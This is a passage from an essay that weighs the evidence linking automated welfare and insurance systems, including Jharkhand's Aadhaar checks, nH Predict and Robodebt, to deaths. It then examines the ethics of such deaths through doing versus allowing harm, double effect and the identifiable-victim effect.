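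There is better evidence on whether the checks deprived people of food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, examines the introduction of the fingerprint machines in a programme serving 15.1 million people. The state brought in the checks earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others, which allowed a fair comparison between the two groups.

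The checks were mainly meant to reduce theft from the system, but they did not, and they made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number fared worse, receiving food worth about 10 per cent less on average. That average can hide very different outcomes. If every household lost a tenth of its grain, few people would be in danger of starving, but if one household in ten lost all of it, some might be.

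Later the state began using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop, assuming that dealers still held any grain they had not recorded as sold. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that reached households. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because it rests mainly on comparing the periods before and after the change.

The same economists traced a sample of cancelled ration cards and found that close to nine in ten belonged to real households, although the government had described the cancelled cards as fake. Some of these households may have moved away or become ineligible, so not all of the cancellations were necessarily wrong.

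The study supports one step in the activists' argument, that identity checks took food away from some people entitled to it. It did not measure deaths, and a survey of a few thousand households would have been far too small to detect a change in them. The claim that particular people died as a result still depends on the disputed accounts of each case.

Officials in Delhi and at the identity authority maintained that the rules forbade refusing people food merely because they had no Aadhaar number or the machine had failed. On that view, local staff were at fault. But a dealer who hands over grain without a recorded match may later have to explain where it went, while a dealer who sends someone away does not. This can give dealers a reason not to use the written exception, which then does little for hungry families.

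### nH Predict

The American case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. After a stroke or a bad fall, a patient may go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing and therapy. Medicare pays only while the patient needs that level of care, so someone has to decide when the need has ended.

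A company called naviHealth has done that work for UnitedHealth since July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020. naviHealth's staff use a tool called nH Predict, which compares a new patient with earlier ones. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they may regain, how much help they will need at home, and how likely they are to return to hospital.

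About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve further coverage but cannot deny it. A coordinator who doubts that care is still necessary sends the case to one of about 122 doctors for a decision. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict, which it has also described as "a guide".

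Even if all of this is true, the tool can influence when cover ends without the doctor ever seeing its prediction. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, though it says that the coordinator's clinical judgment ultimately determines the timing. A patient whose case reaches a doctor on day 15 may lose cover on day 16, ten days earlier than if the review had been on day 25.

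*Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents showed naviHealth managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff could meet it only by ending the stay on the predicted day. If they applied it to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one person stay longer only if others left early.

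Such a target would misuse even an excellent prediction. If five similar patients need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days of care, a tool that predicts 17 days for each is exactly right on average. But if the insurer stops paying after 17 days, two of them lose care they need, one of them 11 days too soon. A coordinator with a target cannot make these patients recover faster, but can more easily change when their cover ends.

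#### The figure of 90 per cent

Several patients and families have sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, in a case named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. They allege that the company knew nH Predict had a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. It can't be read as an error rate because, as the lawsuit also alleges, very few patients appeal.

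Suppose that an insurer refuses 1,000 patients, ten of them appeal, and nine win. The reversal rate is 90 per cent. Based on the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate across all 1,000 refusals could be anywhere from 0.9 per cent, if it was right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 99.9 per cent, if it was wrong about all of them. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may well be below 90 per cent, but some of the patients with the strongest cases will be too ill to appeal.

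The reversal rate also applies to refusals of cover, which UnitedHealth says its doctors decided, not to nH Predict's predictions. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing each predicted stay with the care the patient turned out to need, including for patients who were never refused cover. Still, if UnitedHealth does lose nine appeals in ten, as alleged, that is a bad sign, and the company has reason to examine the refusals that nobody challenged.

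#### The Senate's figures

*Refusal of Recovery*, a US Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report on refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. A federal court relied on the subcommittee's finding that refusals more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

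This striking rise is weak evidence about the software, because the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff, policies and reviews along with its tool, and any of them could have raised the rate. Insurers had also relaxed some approval rules in 2020 because of the pandemic, so that year's rate may have been unusually low. These figures are for prior authorisation, the decision on whether a patient may begin a course of care, whereas the dispute over predicted stays is mostly about when care ends. UnitedHealth says its doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation.

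#### The lawsuit and the deaths

The Lokken case began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, including those for negligence and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care.

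On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, some dating back to January 2017, including analyses of nH Predict, projections of the savings from buying naviHealth, and records of the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and doctors. The company must also identify the staff who took part in refusing cover to 300 potential class members. UnitedHealth had argued that nothing from before July 2019 was relevant because it did not use nH Predict until then. The judge thought the earlier records could show what changed afterwards.

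The staff records may matter most. If reviews rewarded coordinators for matching the predicted stay, it will be hard to argue that the tool was only a guide. But the case is moving slowly. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group noted in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that neither side had yet questioned a fact witness under oath or begun to argue over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

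Relatives now represent several patients who have died, including Carol Clemens, who entered a nursing facility in December 2023 after a severe blood disorder. According to the lawsuit, as Hilton recounts it, her doctor had prescribed a month of therapy, but UnitedHealth stopped covering it after ten days, when she could not walk unaided or speak more than a few words. She lost an appeal, went home because she could not afford to stay, and fell three days later. Doctors found a severe bleed in her brain. She was alive and back in a nursing facility in April 2024, but by August 2026 her estate had replaced her in the case.

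The plaintiffs describe a plausible way for a refusal to lead to a serious injury, but theirs is only one side's account, and it does not establish why she died. The court probably won't establish that either, because the surviving claims concern who made the decisions. The judge dismissed the others partly because they would have required the court to judge whether patients were entitled to more care. The families could therefore win without any finding that a refusal caused a death, or lose because doctors made every decision, even if some of those decisions were fatal.

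There is also no reliable count of the people affected. The proposed class covers UnitedHealth members who have been refused benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The company denies that the tool led to any refusals, so it would presumably say that the class has no members.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, long avoided prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began to test the practice in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse. Medicare says that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, and that the programme is meant to save money and protect patients from unnecessary or unsafe treatment.

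*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular spinal injections for back pain. When he arrived for one in February, he was told he now needed approval. He had to come back about a month later, and the trips took ten hours of driving in all. Doctors and patients have called the Medicare trial "horrendous" and complained of red tape.

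The reported harms are errors, delays and untreated pain, and no death appears to have been publicly tied to the trial. This is only modestly reassuring, because Tahir was writing less than six months after the trial began, and a small rise in deaths among elderly patients could not be detected without a careful comparison. But a delayed injection for back pain is much less likely to kill someone than the loss of nursing care or food.

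### From official finding to allegation

Robodebt has the strongest evidence of the four, because a public inquiry examined the scheme and concluded that it had driven people to take their own lives. The Jharkhand cases have the next strongest. The authorities accept that people died and that officials cancelled cards in large numbers, and a randomised study shows that identity checks caused some households to lose food. The state disputes that the loss of food caused the deaths.

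Almost every step linking nH Predict to patients' deaths is disputed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes any decisions, and no court or inquiry has ruled on whether a refusal connected with it killed a patient. The link therefore remains an allegation, though court-ordered documents may strengthen or weaken the evidence for the earlier steps. It is too early to place WISeR on this scale.

This order reflects the strength of the evidence linking each system to deaths, and ranking the systems by number of deaths could give a quite different order. When a young man dies within hours of receiving a debt notice, an inquiry has evidence to follow. When an 85-year-old dies two months after leaving a nursing facility, there are usually several possible causes, and few families would think to check when the insurer stopped paying. A system that mostly affects frail people could therefore cause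 many more deaths than Robodebt did without any official body confirming one.

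## Is refusing care a way of killing, and does it matter that no one intends the deaths?

Even if everyone agreed that the insurer in the invented case had caused 20 extra deaths, the insurer could deny that it killed anyone. Its lawyers might point out that the patients died of infections, falls and strokes, and that the company only stopped paying for rehabilitation. They could add that nobody there wanted any patient to die. An armed force whose weapon has shot 20 people it took for enemy fighters can use neither argument.

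The defence that refusing care only allows people to die is separate from the defence that no one intends the deaths. A driver who skids into a pedestrian kills without intending to, while a man who lets his uncle drown for the inheritance intends a death but only allows it.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die. *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, by the philosopher Adam Hosein, gives a standard example. Five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over someone lying injured in the road. It seems wrong to drive on, even though five people will die instead of one if the driver stops.

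The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes how Philippa Foot explained such judgments by the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to stop it, or removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, allows harm. Foot thought that doing harm violates a right against interference, which is generally stronger than a right to help. Her distinction differs from the one between action and inaction. An actor can spoil a play by staying at home, which counts as doing harm. A clerk who types in the code that ends a patient's cover may only be allowing harm, by removing an obstacle to an illness already under way.

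Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason to give rights against interference priority over rights to aid. If other people were allowed to kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must come first, not why rights against interference should.

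James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. In his best-known pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argued that letting people starve is just as bad as killing them. If Rachels is right, the insurer's first defence fails, but the same defence also fails for anyone who spends money on trivial things while others starve.

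Quinn answered that the distinction affects how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, yet a police break-in without good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith and Jones have no justification, so comparing them cannot show whether killing needs a stronger one.

Shelly Kagan also thought that Rachels had drawn too much from one pair of cases, since a factor may matter in some circumstances and not in others. But Kagan also criticized the distinction between killing and letting die, arguing that no version of it both fits ordinary judgments and carries moral weight. One version, for example, says that an agent kills if the victim would have lived had the agent never existed. Kagan imagined a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the king, for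 food. The king refuses and the prince starves. Without the king, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test makes the king a killer, although he only let his brother die. By the same test, an insurer that refuses care kills any patient who would have survived on a rival's better policy had the insurer not existed.

### Withdrawing aid

Ending care is harder to classify than any of these cases because somebody is already providing help. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, examined when withdrawing help amounts to killing. Kazez (2017), in *Less Healthcare, Less Regulation*, retells two of his examples. A Dutch boy plugs a hole in a dyke with his finger, eventually goes home to eat, and many people drown. A factory worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poisonous gas, returns a year later and removes the seal, and his colleagues die.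 Both remove protection they had supplied themselves, but the boy seems to let people die and the worker seems to kill them. McMahan explains the difference by whether the protection still depended on the person's effort. The boy had to keep his finger in the hole, while the worker's seal needed nothing more from him.

On McMahan's account, withdrawing aid is letting die only if the person who withdraws it also supplied it, and the aid either has not begun to work or needs more from that person to continue. Otherwise it is killing. If a firefighter stretches a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy kills the jumper.

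In the easiest case, a charity declines to give. It lets people die rather than killing them, because it has supplied nothing and takes nothing away. The same is true if it cancels a donation before the money arrives, as in McMahan's example of a man who phones his accountant to stop a transfer that would have saved lives in a remote village.

A state that stops a payment withdraws aid already in place, but each month's payment needs new money, so the state is in the Dutch boy's position. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog describes cuts to British public spending as a decision to let people die. It cites an estimate, which it calls contestable, of 335,000 excess deaths from the austerity of the 2010s. Kazez applied McMahan's account to the proposed repeal of the Affordable Care Act and left the answer open. But subsidised insurance needs new money every year, so repealing the Act looks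 more like the boy's case than the factory worker's.

This covers a parliament that abolishes a benefit, but not an agency whose software stops a payment that the law still grants, because the agency is keeping money it owes. Robodebt went further and demanded money from people who owed nothing, which is closer to taking people's property than to withdrawing aid.

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between doing and allowing is irrelevant to judging governments, because a government acts whichever policy it chooses and has a special responsibility to protect its citizens. Hosein accepts both points but rejects the conclusion. A bodyguard fails in her duty if she lets someone punch her employer, and also if she throws the punch herself. A duty to protect therefore strengthens both the reasons for helping and the reasons against harming, without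 changing the difference between them. Still, the duty gives a citizen whose payment stops a stronger complaint against the government than a stranger has against a charity.

If a policy covers two more weeks of nursing, the money for those weeks arguably no longer belongs to the insurer, because its members paid premiums so that it would pay when they fell ill. McMahan counts aid as needing more from its supplier if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". An insurer that withholds the money therefore resembles the enemy who removes someone else's net more than the firefighter who removes his own, though it might also seem to be in the Dutch boy's position, since each further week of nursing needs another payment. Fiona Woollard's revision of Foot's account supports a similar conclusion. Removing a barrier normally only allows harm, but it can become part of the harmful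 sequence when the barrier belongs to the victim.

Refusing a payment that a patient is entitled to is closer to doing harm than refusing one they have no right to, but it still doesn't clearly count as doing harm. A right to payment is not the same as owning the money. A borrower who fails to repay a loan has not robbed the lender, even if the lender then can't afford medicine. This may be a reason not to classify every such case as either doing or allowing harm. Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, treats "denials of resources" as a third category with its own moral weight, which depends largely on who has a right to the resource. This category fits insurance better than the other two.

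*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, objects that ownership brings a moral judgment into a test that should be neutral. If withdrawing aid counts as killing because the victim had a right to the aid, it is circular to say that it was wrong because it was killing.

Persson and Savulescu propose asking instead whether the death would have happened if the agent had made no decision at all. For an insurer, the answer depends on whether cover continues by default. Ending cover that would otherwise continue causes the death, while not renewing cover that lapses every two weeks lets the patient die. An insurer could switch from one arrangement to the other by changing a software setting, and it is hard to believe that this would make its decisions easier to justify. Persson and Savulescu would agree, since they think the distinction between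 causing a death and letting someone die has no moral weight.

Whether a patient was entitled to the care seems to matter more than whether refusing it counts as killing. A patient whose policy covers the care has a serious complaint either way, while one whose cover has properly run out has a much weaker complaint. Judging the insurance case therefore requires finding out how many of the 10,000 patients were still entitled to rehabilitation when it ended.

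McMahan had doubts about the distinction too. At the end of his 1993 article, he considered a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the entire life of the additional person who would die.

### What does an insurer intend?

The defence that nobody wanted the deaths relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians. Many people think only the tactical bombing is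 permissible. The terror bomber needs the civilians to die, while the tactical bomber would be glad if they all survived.

Under the doctrine of double effect, it isn't enough that the harm is unintended. In the doctrine's traditional Catholic form, the act must also not be wrong in itself, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good result must be important enough to compensate for the harm. Michael Walzer added that people who foresee such harm must try to reduce it, even if they have to accept some loss or risk themselves.

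Insurers usually describe their aim as avoiding bad care. Fortune (2024) reports that after the killing of Brian Thompson, who ran UnitedHealth's insurance business, the parent company's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told employees that the company guards against "unsafe or unnecessary care". Ending care that is actually unnecessary harms nobody and needs no special justification. The doctrine is relevant when patients need the care and the insurer ends it to save money.

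Writing about euthanasia in Boston Review, Frances Kamm suggests a test for intention. A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death, does not intend the death if she would give the drug even if she thought the patient would survive it. The insurer passes this test because it saves the cost of the rehabilitation whether or not anyone dies. But Kamm also thinks the doctor kills the patient, so passing the test does not support the insurer's other defence, that refusing care is not killing.

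The insurer intends its patients to go without paid rehabilitation, which is bad for them. Critics of double effect ask how a harm can be a mere side effect when it is very close to what the agent intends. This objection is strong against someone who switches off a ventilator to save electricity and claims not to intend the death that follows within minutes. It is much weaker against the insurer, because if the extra risk of death falls entirely on two in every 1,000 patients who lose their rehabilitation, the other 998 are no more likely to die than before.

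The requirement that the good result compensate for the harm is harder to meet. Suppose each shortened stay saves $5,000. The insurer then saves $50 million, or $2.5 million for each extra death. The insurer has a case if the money pays for treatment that saves 40 other members, but a very weak one if it pays for a larger dividend, however sincerely the managers regret the deaths.

In a variant of the example, ending rehabilitation saves nothing directly, because patients who go home need equally expensive care there. The insurer gains only because some patients die sooner and make no further claims. If everyone survived, it would abandon the policy, so by Kamm's test it intends the deaths. The two policies could look identical from outside, with the same letters and the same 20 deaths. An investigator would have to examine the insurer's financial projections to see whether they included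 savings from patients' deaths.

Even this insurer differs from the terror bomber. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that some harmful choices are especially hard to justify because they presume that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. He distinguished using people from removing them as obstacles. The terror bomber uses civilians, because without them he would have nobody to terrorise. The insurer that profits from deaths treats its expensive patients as obstacles, and would have done just as well if they had never joined.

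Hosein retells a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore in which an Oklahoma father poisoned his eight-year-old son to collect the boy's life insurance. The father used his son, because without the boy there would have been no payout. Quinn thought that using people is worse than removing them as obstacles, other things being equal. But it is hardly a defence to say that an innocent person was removed to save money rather than used.

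Soldiers who shoot enemy fighters also remove obstacles, since they would be content if the fighters had never turned up. In this respect the weapon case is more like that of the insurer that profits from deaths than that of the terror bomber. If the weapon's attack is still permissible, something about the people it kills must explain why.

### Liability to attack

The usual explanation is that enemy fighters are liable, meaning they have lost the right not to be attacked. On the traditional view, all combatants are liable because they take part in the fighting. McMahan and other critics think that soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose this right. On their view, only those who fight for an unjust cause are liable. Both sides agree that most civilians are not liable.

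Patients are never liable to be killed, because being ill and expensive to treat doesn't threaten anyone in a way that could forfeit the right to life. A patient who stops paying premiums may lose the right to cover but keeps the right not to be killed. Even if heavy drinkers should have lower priority for a liver transplant, as some people think, that only weakens their claim to the organ.

Lethal allocation can therefore be harder to justify than targeting. If all 20 people in the weapon case are liable to be killed, the attack may wrong none of them. Refusing care to the 20 patients can't be justified this way, because none of them has done anything to lose their rights. This is decisive against the insurer that profits from deaths, since it intends to kill these patients or let them die.

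In the ordinary insurance case, the comparison depends on whether the insurer does harm or allows it. A stranger may decline a rescue that requires extreme sacrifice even if the person in danger is not liable to be harmed. The fact that patients are not liable therefore counts little against the charity, and it counts most against the insurer when they still have a right to the care.

### Foreseen civilian deaths

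A death from allocation seems closest to a civilian death in war that the attacker foresees but does not intend, since patients are not liable to be killed and the ordinary insurer does not intend their deaths. A pilot bombing an arms factory and an insurer shortening nursing stays can both estimate the deaths in advance, and both would prefer that no one died.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The pilot's act is harder to justify because a bomb plainly does harm, whereas ending cover may only allow it. But the insurer has taken its patients' money in return for protecting them, while the pilot has promised nothing to the families living near the factory.

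An insurer's refusal to provide care its patients have paid for is more like a naval blockade than a bombing raid. The sailors may not fire at anyone, but they stop food and medicine from getting through, and civilians die of hunger and disease. Few people would accept that the navy had merely let those civilians die, especially if the civilians had already paid for the cargo.

The analogy is weaker for triage. When a doctor moves a ventilator from one patient to save five others, people usually think she is letting the first patient die, and she acts to save lives in immediate danger. Her choice is more like deciding which drowning swimmers to rescue.

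If allocation deaths resemble foreseen civilian deaths, the rules that protect civilians suggest what an insurer or benefits agency should do. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rules on precaution require armed forces to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimise such harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to move them away from military objectives as far as feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the tactical bomber in philosophers' examples never seems to have a duty to warn anyone.

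To apply proportionality, an insurer would have to estimate the deaths before changing its policy and name the benefit that is supposed to justify them. That benefit would have to be more concrete than "efficiency", though paying for a particular treatment might be enough. Even this would be a large change, because an insurer that never estimates the deaths cannot weigh them against anything.

Precaution would require the insurer to look for a less deadly way to achieve much the same result. Suppose the 2,000 frailest of the 10,000 patients account for 15 of the 20 expected deaths. If every shortened stay saves the same amount, exempting those patients would cost the insurer a fifth of its savings and prevent three-quarters of the deaths. Walzer's condition suggests the insurer should accept that cost. It should also give patients enough notice to appeal or arrange other care, and keep paying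 while an appeal is pending. A benefits agency should check a doubtful record before stopping a payment, just as an armed force must verify a target before attacking it.

Commanders must also call off an attack once it is clear that the harm will be excessive. An insurer with a similar duty could not wait for its death rate to rise, since random variation would hide 20 extra deaths. It would have to track earlier signs, such as falls and hospital readmissions, and investigate individual deaths. Officials running Robodebt had reports of suicides but kept averaging incomes for more than two years.

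These rules set only a minimum standard. They apply between enemies and permit many civilian deaths if the military advantage is great enough. An insurer that followed them could still wrong a patient by refusing covered care, because a large saving does not entitle the insurer to break its promise.

### When an algorithm settles who is harmed

Philosophers developed these principles for human agents. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether they still apply to "autonomised harming", in which an algorithm decides whether to cause harm and to whom. She has self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in mind, but the question also arises for an allocation system that ends care without human review.

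Eggert holds that people keep their right not to be harmed when somebody hands the decision to a machine. The difficulty is that violating a right normally means breaching a duty, and machines do not have duties. A person killed by a machine might then seem merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, which Eggert finds unsatisfactory.

Some reasons against harming seem to concern the person who does the harm. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, and part of the reason may be that the pusher uses him. If a robot pushed him, that part of the reason might no longer apply, so delegating a wrongful act could seem to make it permissible. Eggert suggests relying instead on reasons that concern the victim, such as the right not to be harmed.

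Allocation is in some ways easier to deal with. A patient's claim to care that the policy covers does not depend on who or what made the decision. Eggert's puzzles also arise only for systems that act with considerable independence from people. A fixed income limit or a MELD score does not, and the conduct that needs justifying is that of the people who chose the rule.

Eggert argues that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter in one respect than those for soldiers. A frightened soldier with seconds to decide may have an excuse for killing the wrong person, but a machine cannot have one. Similarly, in insurance, a nurse who misjudges a patient at the end of a long shift may deserve some leniency, but a company that spends months building a tool like nH Predict has time to test it.

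Intention is the hardest concept to apply to automated systems. Suppose an insurer trains software to choose the length of stay that minimises each patient's total cost over the following year. Patients who die early often cost less, so the software might learn to end care soonest for the people most likely to die without it. It would then be pursuing the same policy as an insurer that profits from deaths, although no manager had intended this. Eggert describes a similar problem with a weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. Investigators cannot tell whether the civilian deaths were a side effect unless they can find out which result the system was pursuing.

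The managers' position changes once they learn that their software saves money through early deaths. Quinn imagined a passenger on a train heading for a person tied to the track. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. Quinn thought the passenger kills that person, even though he does nothing, because the train is serving his purpose. Managers who knowingly leave the software running for the savings are in much the same position as the passenger.

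## Does an identified life count for more than a statistical one?

An insurer could also argue that its decision endangered no one in particular. In the insurance case, the decision raised each patient's risk of dying by 0.2 percentage points, and nobody could have known which 20 people would die as a result. This argument helps the insurer only if a statistical death matters less morally than the death of someone already known to be in danger.

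In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling described how differently people respond to identified and statistical lives. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". But if a few more patients will die because hospitals get slightly worse without a new sales tax, hardly anyone gives money.

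Schelling did not think this was irrational. Econlib quotes the economist Robert Frank on another of Schelling's examples, in which a community spends millions to rescue someone from a mine but refuses to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save a life a year. Schelling argued that people value the two purchases differently because abandoning a known victim is quite unlike accepting a small risk of a crash themselves. That explains the spending but doesn't show that it is right, because people can value the wrong things.

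The essay also changed how governments value safety. In *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, Banzhaf credits Schelling with the crucial step of thinking about risk instead of individual lives. If 1,000 people would each pay $20,000 to avoid a 0.2 per cent risk of death, they would together pay $20 million to prevent two deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

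The urge to save people in visible danger is usually called the "rule of rescue", a term from the bioethicist Albert Jonsen. In *Bentham in a box*, Jonsen (1986) compared health planners who weigh the costs and effects of medical technologies to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The rule conflicts with the planners' approach because a hospital that follows it may spend as much on one dying patient as it would take to prevent several deaths elsewhere. McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, add that people also apply the rule to some conditions that do not threaten life.

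Suppose a mining company has money for only one project. It can rescue a miner trapped underground, who will otherwise certainly die, or make a repair that removes a 0.2 per cent risk of death from each of 1,000 other miners. The repair saves two lives on average. The trapped miner is an identified life, meaning a particular person known to be in danger, whether or not anyone knows his name. But he is also in far greater danger than the others, and will die sooner. Anyone who favours the rescue has to say which of these differences matters.

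### What the experiments found

Psychologists have also struggled to separate identification from the features that usually come with it. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of the preference for identified victims: vivid details about the victim, the certainty of death, the share of the endangered group that could be saved, and whether the danger had already struck. They gave 127 people pairs of short scenarios that differed in one of these respects. Some rated each scenario separately, and the rest compared the two.

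Only the share of the group that would be saved had a clear effect in both versions. Among people who rated the scenarios separately, 51 per cent gave higher priority to saving all 25 people who die each year at one highway interchange than to saving 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, and 15 per cent did the reverse. Personal details made no significant difference. When people compared an anonymous crash victim with a young secretary on her way to visit her parents, 35 out of 40 thought saving one was as important as saving the other.

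This makes the preference hard to defend, because the share depends on how we define the group. The trapped miner is one out of one if the group is the people in the tunnel, and one out of 1,001 if it is the whole workforce. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible 10 per cent of the population. It probably makes no sense to treat this differently from a disease that everyone is susceptible to and that kills 10 per cent.

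Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated the effect of identification more cleanly by identifying victims only with a number that revealed nothing about them. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens and then took the tokens away from half of them, chosen by lot. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 from the others.

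A second experiment asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate some of the $5 they had just earned to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letters described several families. One version said the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, without identifying the family, and the other said it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average in the first case and $2.33 in the second.

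These differences are large for such a slight change in wording or timing, but the studies were small and the second result only just reached statistical significance. Later work suggests the effect is generally weak. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was larger in some conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child living in poverty.

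One well-known demonstration has also failed to replicate. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference.

Even a strong effect would not show that identified lives matter more. People might give more to Rokia because her story moves them, and a health service that followed their example would give priority to patients whose stories reach the newspapers. But this explanation does not show that the preference is mistaken, since people can be moved by things that matter.

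The experiments are more useful as a check on claims about common intuition. Some philosophers support the rescue partly because they think most people would, but in three of Jenni and Loewenstein's four direct comparisons, the most common answer was that the two cases were equally important. The donation studies also concern voluntary gifts. A donor can choose a cause out of sympathy, but an insurer should not decide that way about care its members have paid for.

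Arguing people out of their preference for identified victims may not help statistical ones. When Small and colleagues taught people about the preference, those people gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. Mining company managers who learned to distrust their feelings about the trapped miner might leave him there and still not make the repair.

### Comparing one complaint with another

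The best-developed defence of the rescue comes from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no individual could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, its leading proponent, compares people's objections one at a time. On his view, a thousand people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death, because no single person suffers all the headaches.

Contractualists disagree about how to compare objections when people face risks. An ex ante complaint is based on the risk a decision gave someone before anyone knew the outcome, while an ex post complaint is based on the harm that person actually suffers. Johann Frick argues for using ex ante complaints, and *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) sets out and criticises his argument. If the company chooses the repair, the trapped miner can object that it left him to certain death. If it chooses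 the rescue, each of the others can object only to a 0.2 per cent risk. The miner's complaint is 500 times as great as any of theirs, and they can't add theirs together under contractualism, so the company should rescue him.

Frick supports this approach with a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die of a virus. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other prevents the paralysis but gives each child a 0.1 per cent risk of dying. A parent with one child could reasonably choose the second. If it is the better choice for each child, it seems that none of them could object to a policy of using it for all, even though about 1,000 children will die.

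In the ex post reply, what matters is what happens to those 1,000. A child who dies loses far more than one who cannot use a leg, and the loss is just as great if nobody could have named the child beforehand. The same reasoning gives the company a case for the repair. Suppose it chooses the rescue instead, and two of the other miners later die in an accident that the repair would have prevented. Each has lost as much as the trapped miner would have lost without the rescue. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, so the two miners' complaints would prevail over the trapped miner's.

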